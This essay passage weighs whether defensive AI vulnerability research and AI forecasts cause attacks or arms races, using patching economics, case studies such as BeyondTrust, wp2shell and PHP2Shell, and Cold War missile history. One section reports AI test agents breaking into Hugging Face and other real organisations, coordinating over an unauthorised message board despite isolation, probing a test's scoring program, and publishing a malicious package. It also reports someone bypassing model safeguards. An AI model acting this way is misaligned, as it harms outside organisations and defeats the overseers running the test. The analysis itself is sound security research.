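*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) centres on how the people who publish security fixes are often in a very different position from the people who need to install them. It separates "leading-edge" organisations, which have large security teams and adopt new defences quickly, from "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software and treat security as one cost among many. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

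Murphy and Stone argue that neglect of this kind has made some economic sense. Like Zhuo and colleagues, they think a shortage of skilled attackers has protected small targets. Most attacks need a person at several steps, and some potential attackers have well-paid legal jobs or fear arrest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a small firm costs $5,000 in skilled labour and has a one in ten chance of yielding $20,000. The expected return is $2,000, which is less than the attack costs. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the firm becomes a good target even though its defences are no worse.

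Murphy and Stone conclude that the usual analysis of the offence-defence balance doesn't fit firms that don't invest in security. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that defenders can gain the advantage when both sides invest heavily, but these firms never reach that level of investment. Firms tend to spend much more on security after an attack than before one, so Murphy and Stone expect many to react only after suffering serious damage.

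This argument is mainly about AI in general. If attackers use ordinary commercial models to lower their costs, small firms would be in danger even without any defensive research. Defensive research adds to the danger mainly by producing more published fixes, which attackers can study and use against organisations that are slow to install them. It can also help those organisations, for example when a cloud provider repairs its own servers without its customers having to do anything. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that some of the leading firms' investment benefits their users in this way. They wrote in 2025, before Project Glasswing, and they offer an economic argument with survey figures but don't measure attacks on small firms.

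### Who gains from the same patch

A single programme can help an organisation that installs fixes quickly and harm one that installs them slowly. In a hypothetical example, a programme publishes fixes for 1,000 flaws in products that both organisations use. Without the programme, attackers would have found one of these flaws and used it before a fix existed. With the programme, they turn two of the published fixes into attacks, each a week after publication. Two in 1,000 is close to Google's rate of 0.23%, but the other numbers are invented.

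| Organisation | Attacks it faces without the programme | Attacks it faces with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Installs fixes within two days | 1 | 0 |
| Installs fixes after 43 days | 1 | 2 |

The programme helps the organisation that updates quickly and harms the slow one. If attackers would have found three of the flaws on their own, both organisations would gain, because the programme would reduce attacks on the slow one from three to two. Whether slow organisations gain therefore depends on the rediscovery rate. The rate matters less for quick ones, which can hardly lose from a published fix.

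Differences in patching speed may reconcile Mosk's results with Google's. The firms Mosk studied found more flaws and fixed them as fast as before, so they probably became safer, as did customers who update automatically. Organisations that took 43 days to patch had more published flaws to deal with, and attackers were using more n-days. Neither source links attacks to how quickly the victims updated, so the losses of slow organisations are inferred, not measured.

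Countries may also gain unequally. Mosk compares the programme's effect to an export control, because firms in China and Russia could not use the model while mostly American firms removed flaws from their products. He asks whether the excluded countries will build their own defensive models in response, which would accelerate the race. Rival governments also have reason to worry because Mythos Preview can write exploits as well as find flaws. Mosk has no data on how governments reacted.

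### What counts of reported flaws cannot show

Counts of published flaws include only those that people chose to announce. A firm that publishes twice as many flaws may have found twice as many, or may have started announcing flaws it used to fix quietly. In either case, the count doesn't measure how many flaws remain undiscovered, and that number could grow even while the number of fixes doubles.

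The counts also don't reliably show which flaws AI found. Public records have no standard label for this, and according to Google, cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting a public identifier. As a result, the counts understate AI's contribution. They also omit some of the safest repairs, because server-side repairs leave customers with nothing to install and attackers with no announcement to study.

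Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, which complicates Mosk's main comparison. Since 2021 they have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If Beijing had tightened these rules in April 2026, Chinese firms would have published fewer flaws and the model would have looked more effective than it was. But Mosk found that Chinese firms published somewhat more flaws in their own products after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. He can't rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of public databases altogether.

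Counts of exploited flaws have different problems. A flaw that spies used against one embassy counts the same as one that criminals used against 10,000 companies. The counts include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and some firms in Mosk's treated group help detect them. The best outcome of defensive research is that a firm fixes a flaw before any attacker finds it, but that leaves the same record as a flaw that no attacker would ever have found.

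Researchers could close some of these gaps by combining existing data. Verizon's analysis draws on more than a billion records of when scanners detected unpatched flaws, according to CISO Platform. Mosk's data identify the firms whose published flaws rose most after the launch. By adding a record of break-ins, researchers could check whether organisations that updated late suffered more attacks through these firms' products after April 2026, and whether those that updated quickly suffered fewer.

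## Case reports of defensive work that led to attacks or stopped them

Unlike counts of flaws and attacks, the dates in a single case can sometimes show whether an attacker learned of a flaw from the people who fixed it. An attacker who starts hours after a fix appears has probably studied the fix, while one who was already preparing an attack did not need it. Nearly all the cases with good dates come from software security, where companies publish timelines. A government that acted rashly on a forecast would have little reason to publish a timeline.

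### The BeyondTrust flaw

BeyondTrust sells software that lets technicians control a company's computers remotely. On 31 January 2026, AI agents built by the security company Hacktron found a flaw in it that let a stranger run commands on a customer's system without logging in. Intel 471's *CVE-2026-1731 finding a critical RCE in an age of AI-driven vulnerability research* explains that the agents searched for code resembling flaws people had already found elsewhere.

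According to *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust*, by Hacktron co-founders Jaiswal and Pedhapati, BeyondTrust confirmed the flaw the day it received the report and had protected its cloud customers by 2 February. About 8,500 customer-run systems were also reachable from the internet, and their owners had to install the fix by hand unless they had turned on automatic updates. BeyondTrust released that fix and announced the flaw on 6 February. Hacktron withheld the technical details to give these customers time to install it.

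Defenders had little time to respond. Hive Pro (2026) dates the first public demonstration code for CVE-2026-1731 to 10 February, four days after the announcement. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 13 February, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-1731*.

The cloud customers clearly gained, because they had the fix before the public knew about the flaw. For the others, the benefit depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway, and the product's history suggests they might have. Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability* describes an earlier flaw in the same software, which came to light only after hackers linked to China had used it to break into the US Treasury in late 2024. Hacktron's method also makes rediscovery more likely, since anyone with similar tools can look for code that resembles old flaws.

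Without Hacktron, the most likely outcome was therefore a repeat of the Treasury case, with a few skilled spies quietly attacking valuable targets. With Hacktron, many more attackers learned of the flaw at once, but every customer could get a fix. Rescorla compared these two scenarios, but the public record doesn't contain the number of victims in the one that happened, let alone in the other.

### A WordPress flaw that attackers tried within hours

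Attackers moved faster still in July 2026. The security company Searchlight Cyber had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over websites that run WordPress, the publishing software. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* dates publication of the flaw to 17 July. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records the first suspicious probing at 23:29 UTC that day and the first clear attempt to exploit the flaw 13 minutes later. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, could watch this traffic directly but could not tell whether the first probes came from attackers or curious researchers.

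Searchlight held back its full explanation of the flaw until 20 July. By then, others had worked out the flaw from the fix and were sharing code to exploit it. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, saw attackers installing back doors on servers they had broken into.

Withholding the details gave BeyondTrust's customers at most a few days and WordPress users hardly any time, because attackers could use the fix to find the flaw. In the earlier worked example, this corresponds to a high w, the chance that attackers turn a published fix into an attack. Early warning is therefore very valuable to whoever gets it. Searchlight Cyber says its own customers began protecting themselves two days before the announcement, while everyone else had to rush to do so before attackers struck.

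The flaw existed only in versions released since December 2025, so attackers had little more than seven months to find it. Searchlight argues that AI has made everyone equally better at finding flaws, which would mean that somebody else would soon have found this one. Searchlight may be right, but it sells early warnings and benefits if customers believe this argument.

### PHP2Shell

The PHP2Shell case has the most detailed timeline, and its central question is still unanswered. Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Together, they affected almost every version released in over a decade.

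| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August | Ryan Austin of the security company Calif finds ways to attack PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw to PHP's developers |
| 19 August | Wiz finds the same flaw independently |
| 24 August | Wiz reports it |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' identifiers spread on a forum and social media |
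| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, about 02:00 UTC | More attempts begin to reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | The security company Chainguard releases software containing the fix, over six hours early |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP's developers release the official fix, a day ahead of the original plan |

OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* reports the August dates from the finders' own timelines. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports the PHP Foundation's account of the leaks.

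Calif was working for Patch the Planet, a defensive programme in which OpenAI gives researchers its models to search open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that security engineers check each finding before it reaches the volunteers and staff who maintain a project, then help them write and test the fix. PHP needed that help, as the foundation behind the language has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. PHP's developers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024, but work on a fix kept stalling.

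Somebody tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, the attempt came through a commercial anonymising network, which led Amazon's researchers to suspect a real attacker. The researchers don't know where the attacker got the information or whether the attempt would have worked on an ordinary website.

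The two main explanations for the attack lead to opposite conclusions about whether the research helped. The attacker may have found the flaws alone, as Wiz had done two months earlier. In that case someone would have attacked PHP even without Calif, and the research saved many websites because a fix was almost ready. Or the information may have leaked. By mid-October many companies had received the fix in advance to prepare updates, and the information was spreading further than intended. The consultant who posted the identifiers on 20 October said a contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. If the attacker learned of the flaws through such a leak, the defensive project gave him the means to attack.

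The later attempts are easier to explain. Those at 02:00 came about six hours after Calif's video, copies of which helped people work out the attack. They came more than five hours before Chainguard released its fix, so that release can't have caused them. PHP's developers blamed Chainguard for giving attackers a fix to study while most users had none, and Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision.

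**How much damage followed.** Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, reported thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions. Confirmed break-ins were far rarer. The largest known campaign targeted firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, whose administration pages use PHP. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* describes how the security company Dream reconstructed the campaign from the attackers' logs. The attackers, whom Dream suspects of links to China, found 19,000 firewalls on the internet, picked 240 that were vulnerable and broke into 24. They stole login credentials from one victim, an organisation affiliated with the US government.

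The attack worked only about one time in ten, even though the attackers could prepare for one exact type of device. It also required a second flaw, in the Linux operating system, that had been public since May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that Palo Alto issued its own fix for that second flaw on 25 November. The attackers therefore used two published flaws, and fixing either one sooner would have protected the firewalls. According to Palo Alto, about 0.02% of its customers' devices were affected and open to the internet.

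About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts in the article thought people had overestimated the danger. One of them, the consultant Daniel Card, added that "nobody can see the whole internet". Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs a security company, warned in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later.

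The announcement also caused harm apart from any attacks. Britain took 32 government services offline while staff installed updates, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, and Australia's cyber agency shut down the website hosting its advice on the flaws. The fix did not reach everyone. Nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported, although some distributors adapted the fix for old versions. On 23 October, PHP's developers announced a related flaw that remained even in the updated versions.

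Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* raises an objection to the research. People had studied the weakness since 2024 without finding a way to exploit it, so one could argue that it was harmless until AI made it usable, and that Calif created the danger while trying to protect websites.

The objection is unconvincing because Calif was not the only one who could have done it. Wiz needed just 18 days more, and Austin says that he used no models or tools that other people lacked. Once such models were on sale, the weakness was no longer harmless, whoever looked first. The chance of rediscovery seems to have been far above the 5.76% a year that RAND estimated for an older private stock of flaws. Suppose it was 80%. Under Rescorla's inequality, finding the flaw then does net good if the quiet phase of attacks would do more than a quarter as much harm as the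 public wave. That condition is easy to meet for software on most of the world's websites.

But Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol, and both are expert teams that chose to search PHP in the same month. Criminals with the same model might have looked elsewhere or failed. ITPro reports that a person at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar flaw from 2004. Two quick discoveries by professionals make a discovery by attackers much more plausible, but they don't show how likely it is.

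The research probably helped websites that could update, especially Cloudflare's customers, since its firewall began blocking attempts about nine hours before the announcement. It may well have harmed owners of unsupported versions, who now face a public attack with no official fix. Without the research, any attack might have been secret and aimed at more important targets.

### Flaws that attackers had already found

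The research clearly helps when attackers already know about a flaw. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws, had found one in SQLite, a small database program built into most phones and browsers. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw but could not tell which one, so they passed the clues to colleagues, who searched for it with Big Sleep. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before the attackers could use it widely.

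Attackers had already found this flaw, so there is no need to estimate how likely they were to rediscover it. The fix could hardly have taught them anything, though it could have taught others. Google was reporting its own product's success, however, and did not publish its evidence about the attackers. Human analysts also supplied the clues, so the case shows only what an AI agent can do when someone has already narrowed the search.

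In May 2026, Google reported that attackers had used AI to develop a zero-day, and that Google had helped to stop them. The case supports the view that AI makes rediscovery more likely, and attackers who can find flaws with AI depend less on what defenders publish. It also fits the doubt about whether PHP's weakness would have stayed harmless.

### Break-ins during tests of AI models

AI companies test how well their models can hack so they know which safeguards to add before release. In 2026, some of these tests directly harmed outsiders.

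Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

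On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar accidents, in which three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), one of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

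The harm these accidents added is easier to judge than the harm added by publishing a flaw. Someone else might have found the flaw a month later, but nobody else was about to run OpenAI's test against Hugging Face, so all of that harm counts against the testing.

The benefit is harder to measure. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, presents the attack as a preview of what typical attackers will be able to do within months, and says that many organisations now see an urgent need to improve their security. It suits OpenAI to describe its accident as a warning. A test that stayed inside its sandbox could have measured the same skills, though it would probably have alarmed fewer people. The accidents also led to more caution, and by late October OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models offline.

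### Security-testing tools in criminal hands

Criminals reused defenders' tools long before AI agents existed. Cobalt Strike, which the security researcher Raphael Mudge released in 2012, lets testers imitate a skilled intruder inside a client's network. Its owner, now Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals obtained pirated copies, and ransomware gangs came to rely on them.

Action against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool sold by Fortra, came late but was substantial. In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and a security association for hospitals obtained an American court order that let them shut down servers running pirated copies. Microsoft had linked such copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on health care organisations. In June 2024, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers, and Europol, the EU's police agency,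 reported that providers had taken down 593 by the end of the week. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies had fallen by 80% in two years.

Even so, that result came more than a decade after the tool's release, and criminals had used pirated copies for years by then. Attacks also may not have fallen as much as the number of pirated copies, because criminals can switch to other tools. In 2022, Microsoft had already seen some of them switching to Sliver, a free tool with similar functions.

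Nobody can withdraw a free tool in the same way, and AI testing tools are often free. According to Moses, who writes about Amazon's threat research, criminals ran campaigns in October and early November 2026 with ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing with AI agents. Fortra could refuse a buyer or sue over a pirated copy, but ARTEX's developers can do neither because its open licence lets anyone copy it. They can stop updating the tool, but the published copies stay available, and a newer model may make them more dangerous, as happened with Cochise.

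ARTEX's agents sent parts of their working memory to Amazon's decoy servers, a failure that helped defenders by giving the researchers an inside view of the campaigns. The leak looks like carelessness that more experienced criminals would avoid.

How much the tool added is unclear, because ordinary AI services also work well for criminals. Moses describes a Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attackers behind the PHP2Shell firewall campaign had installed Claude Code, a general programming tool. A testing framework may save criminals like these some work rather than make the attack possible. It would matter more to someone who doesn't know how to organise an attack, but the case reports give little information about who those people are.

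### Selection, missing denominators and attacks that never happened

Cases become public because something about them is striking. Journalists wrote about PHP2Shell because it threatened most of the web, and Google announced the SQLite case because its agent had succeeded. A list of famous cases would therefore contain mostly disasters and triumphs, and few of the ordinary fixes that make up most of the work.

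Calculating a rate from these cases would require knowing how many flaws defensive research has found in total. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt* alone lists 51 write-ups, most of them from 2026, on flaws in phones, browsers, operating systems and other things. PHP2Shell is one of them. If attackers ignored nearly all the others, PHP2Shell is a poor guide to the usual result of Calif's work. Google's figure of 0.23% for all published flaws suggests that attackers do ignore most. But Calif chooses important software and writes about its best finds, so its flaws may attract far more attention than average.

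Some harm also stays hidden, because spies may remain undetected for years and a company that finds them has reasons to keep silent. The decoy servers that recorded so many PHP2Shell attempts can instead make the harm look larger than it is, since they also count attempts that would fail against a real business.

Successful prevention is the hardest outcome to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team publishes fixes for 500 flaws, 20 of which attackers would otherwise have found and used. Attackers then turn five of the fixes into attacks. Only those five attacks would have victims, dates and news reports, so the team's public record would consist of five failures, although it stopped four times as many attacks as it helped to cause. We can say what a fix prevented only in rare cases, such as SQLite, where someone saw the attackers preparing.

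## Historical cases of defences and forecasts that fed a race

The effects of a single software flaw may unfold over days or weeks, but a race between states can last for decades. The best-documented example is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Officials left estimates, testimony and memoirs that historians can use to investigate whether a defence or a forecast changed what a rival built. But historians cannot observe what the rival would have built otherwise, and governments usually had several reasons for building a weapon.

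### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the 1960s both superpowers worked on anti-ballistic missile systems, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads. The United States also developed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Many people believe the United States developed MIRVs because of these defences.

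A defence can leave a country more exposed if a rival's response outlasts the defence itself. In an invented example, one country has 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead, and its rival has 150 missiles with one warhead each, so 50 warheads get through. The rival then puts three warheads on every missile, and 350 of its 450 warheads get through. If the first country later scraps its interceptors and the rival keeps its warheads, all 450 get through, compared with 150 if there had never been a defence.

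In the Stimson Center's essay collection *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, Arbatov and Dvorkin describe a 1966 American campaign about a supposedly imminent, advanced Soviet missile defence. They call the threat completely overblown, since the Soviet Union deployed only a very limited system around Moscow, in 1974. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, opposed building an American equivalent and argued that MIRVs could overwhelm any defence. In 1967 he warned that when either side built up its nuclear forces, even with defensive weapons, the other would react. President Johnson, under pressure at home, approved an American missile defence that year.

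In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences, but they kept their MIRVs, which let one missile carry warheads for several targets. Between 1970 and 1978 the United States added about 5,000 warheads by using MIRVs, roughly doubling its total. Arbatov and Dvorkin describe the Soviet MIRVs, which entered service from 1975, as mainly a response to the American ones.

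### How much of the build-up came from the defence

Some of the officials in charge denied that missile defence was the reason for developing MIRVs. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the decision, quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, telling the Senate in 1968 that planners first wanted MIRVs because in 1961 and 1962 they had more targets than missiles. Defence secretary Melvin Laird told senators a year later that Congress was already paying for the work before anyone knew about the defences around Moscow. McNamara also wanted MIRVs because the extra warheads let him refuse the military's requests for more missiles.

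Other testimony suggests the opposite. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, who told the Senate in 1974 that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defence. He presented them as insurance in case Moscow broke the treaty. But the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had testified in 1969 that MIRVs were a reaction to scattered targets and had nothing to do with missile defence. Krepon concludes that supporters tried out many reasons to see which would be most effective. Their public testimony is therefore a poor guide to their motives.

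According to *The Origin of MIRV*, the navy began planning a new submarine missile in November 1963 whose warheads could reach defended cities. A year later, officials told it to add MIRVs and improve accuracy so that the missile could also destroy hardened military targets. Concern about defences therefore helped to start the missile's development.

If missile defence had been the main reason for MIRVs, the United States should have lost interest in them after the treaty limited such defences in 1972. But the physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the government, recalled that it did not really consider giving them up. Arms Control Wonk (2016) describes a second reason for having them. Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the negotiations, and Henry Kissinger saw MIRVs as a counterweight. The agreement that accompanied the treaty also limited launchers but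 not warheads, which made it more attractive to put several warheads on each launcher. However, continued American interest after 1972 is imperfect evidence about the original motive, because American MIRVs had been in service since 1970, and governments seldom give up a weapon they already have.

Historians also disagree about what would have happened without a defence. The physicist Herbert York argued in 1972 that several military needs and technical projects were leading to MIRVs, so blocking one path would have changed little. *The Origin of MIRV* disputes this on the ground that technology does not lead to deployment by itself, and that governments chose to build these weapons for particular reasons. Green and Long, in the Stimson Center collection, attribute the accurate, high-yield missiles of the 1970s mostly to American leaders' belief that the nuclear balance would influence allies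 and rivals.

On this evidence, missile defence provided a useful argument for MIRVs and helped to start at least one programme. The United States would probably have built many of the same warheads anyway, to hit more targets and match Soviet numbers. Only the additional warheads count towards the net effect of missile defence, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there were. The effect of President Reagan's "Star Wars" programme of the 1980s is also uncertain. Podvig (2013) reports that some people credit it with forcing Soviet concessions, while others think it had much less influence, and that the recollections of Soviet participants contradict each other.

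The comparison with cyberdefence has limits too. Missile defence threatened a rival's ability to strike back after an attack, which both sides considered essential to their survival, while patching a banking app poses no such threat. But a large patching programme could close flaws that foreign intelligence agencies rely on, which would give them a reason to look for new ones.

### The missile gap

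In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that the Soviets were also ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy made this supposed lead, known as the missile gap, a theme of his presidential campaign. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) contains CIA official Howard Stoertz's 1968 review of the agency's forecasts.

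| Date of estimate | Soviet long-range missile force | Period it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

Even the last estimate was somewhat too high. The analysts knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but could not see most of the country. They reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none, and they expected Moscow to build such a valuable weapon quickly. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their bulky first missiles and wait for a better model. Stoertz writes that the analysts would have preferred not to give numbers, but military planners needed them.

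The correction came in 1961, and CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits new uses of aerial and satellite photography. By that September, analysts had definitely identified three sites under construction, according to the intelligence agencies' report reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The better data narrowed the disagreement, but the air force's intelligence chief still believed that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers, partly because he took its aggressive foreign policy as a sign that it had many missiles.

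### Whether the correction slowed anyone down

The American build-up continued for years after September 1961, although it should have slowed then if wrong forecasts had caused it. Arbatov and Dvorkin report that Kennedy inherited 44 long-range missiles, 12 on land and 16 on each of two submarines. By late 1967 the United States had 1,710, with 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. The growth was smaller with bombers included, from 1,850 missiles and bombers to 2,500.

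American strategy is a likelier explanation for the later years. It required the ability to destroy Soviet forces, and the list of targets kept growing. The air force and its allies in Congress and industry also wanted more missiles. In November 1964 McNamara limited the main land-based type to 1,000, when the air force wanted 200 more. But he did so three years after the gap had disappeared and for other reasons, including the cost of an open-ended build-up.

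Stoertz concluded that the estimates "contributed to" the missile-gap crisis but "did not cause it". He blamed Sputnik and public comparisons between Soviet forecasts and American plans. He had a reason to be lenient because he was reviewing his own agency's mistakes. His conclusion is also more about the political crisis than the weapons that followed. Still, the timing supports him, since the alarm began with Sputnik, before the highest estimate.

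The missile gap is good evidence that a wrong forecast can strengthen the case for speed, but much weaker evidence that a correct one leads to restraint. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that discovers a larger lead than it expected can be more careful. The United States made such a discovery in 1961 but kept building. The model leaves out factors that may have mattered most, such as budgets Congress had already approved and a military strategy that required more weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. The build-up then gave the Soviet Union a reason to catch up, and by 1967 it had about 800 missiles in silos.

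In the 1970s, American officials expected that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American missiles in their silos. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), this fear significantly influenced the decision to seek new land-based missiles that could survive an attack and strike back at Soviet silos.

Underestimating a rival can also feed a race. Kienenger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, argues that President Nixon and Kissinger gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority and underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. Because they expected to win, the competition looked better to them than it should have. But American forecasts erred in both directions. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, American analysts expected the first Soviet land-based MIRVs in 1971, at least three years too early, and later underestimated how fast Soviet accuracy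 would improve.

### AI forecasts as arguments for speed

Few people now have access to the private discussions in which governments and companies decide how fast to develop AI, so the evidence resembles the public testimony about MIRVs. It can show that someone read or quoted a forecast, but seldom that they would have decided differently without it.

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended past trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AI could plausibly match human experts by 2027. He also argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and predicted that the government would eventually run its own AI project. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build such AI first. The similarity alone doesn't show that the commission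 got the idea from him, since competition with China was already a common argument in Washington. Even if it did, Aschenbrenner himself favoured speed, so the commission would not have been using a neutral warning in a way he didn't intend.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), fits that description better. It is a detailed story about AI companies racing each other, and in one of its two endings the race kills nearly everyone. In an interview with *The New York Times* in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance indicated that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. The interview shows that a warning reached a senior official and that he still thought in terms of a race. It doesn't show that the warning made him more inclined to race, since he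 could have held the same view before reading it.

Some people suspect that AI companies use warnings to attract money. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suggest that companies that need huge investments mix announcements of small improvements with frightening statements about what their models could do. As evidence, they cite the industry's borrowing and fundraising. But the companies would need just as much money if their warnings were sincere, so this evidence doesn't show whether they are.

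### AI evaluations as arguments for speed and for restraint

Tests of existing models have a more visible effect on policy. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported results from a simulated attack on a company. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier. Each attempt cost about £65, and no public model finished the attack. The centre says defenders have to adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. Faster adoption would speed up the development of new models only if the extra demand helped to pay for them.

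Supporters of open-weight models made a similar argument on 24 July, when a group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta said that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers and that relying on a few closed models is risky. The day before, British and American government testers had published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. It completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The companies probably wrote their statement before seeing these results. They also had commercial reasons to keep open models available.

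On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, reports suggest that the department acted after someone bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their hacking skills. In this case, evidence of what a model could do led to restraint, but officials restricted who could use the models and left Anthropic free to develop stronger ones.

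The calls for a slower pace in September 2026 are harder to trace to any published forecast or test. They came about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed the danger more vividly than a benchmark could. The company leaders who supported Amodei's call may also benefit from a slowdown that preserves their lead. Evaluations probably made the calls more credible, but there is little evidence that evaluations prompted them.

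### Countries that lost access in 2026

The June order also tested how countries react when another government controls a tool they rely on. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the rules for Mythos, the more specialised model. Fable, the more widely used one, became available abroad again on 1 July with stricter safeguards.

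In response, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Many governments were also spending heavily on "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems under their own control. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the cut-off gave other countries a strong security reason to build such systems, and compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then built Galileo, Russia revived its own system, and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

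That comparison probably overstates the effect of the threat to cut off GPS. Russia and China would have wanted independent navigation for their armed forces even if the United States had promised never to interfere. Europe is a better parallel because it was an ally and still paid for its own system.

The dates are also evidence that the June cut-off did not cause the AI programmes. The United Arab Emirates had put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024. Britain set up its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 and launched the unit's £500 million investment phase in April 2026. A British group building an open-weight national model was in the news on 9 June, three days before the order. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a company could hardly have planned and trained so large a model in the five weeks after the order.

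Governments had other reasons to invest, such as growth, prestige and support for their own languages. Earlier American restrictions may also have influenced them. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups with different access to AI chips, and some allies objected to being put in the middle group. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, before its main parts took effect, but other governments had already seen that their access to chips could depend on Washington.

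Losing access can also push a country closer to the one that controls the technology. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips and a large data centre project. About 70% of the sovereign AI projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have a foreign partner, and most of those partners are American. A country that reacts this way becomes more dependent and adds little to a race between rival developers, although it brings them more money.

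Costs support the same conclusion. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for a leading model to cost over $1 billion by 2027, and note that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such work. A smaller country could run open-weight models on its own computers for tens of millions of dollars, or a few hundred million at most. They recommend this as a fallback for hospitals, power grids and other essential services. It would protect these services from another sudden withdrawal without adding a competitor at the front of the race.

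China is the important exception because it has the means to compete. Kimi K3 could be an example of what Mosk asked about, an excluded country building its own models. But Chinese companies were competing with American ones long before Anthropic barred them.

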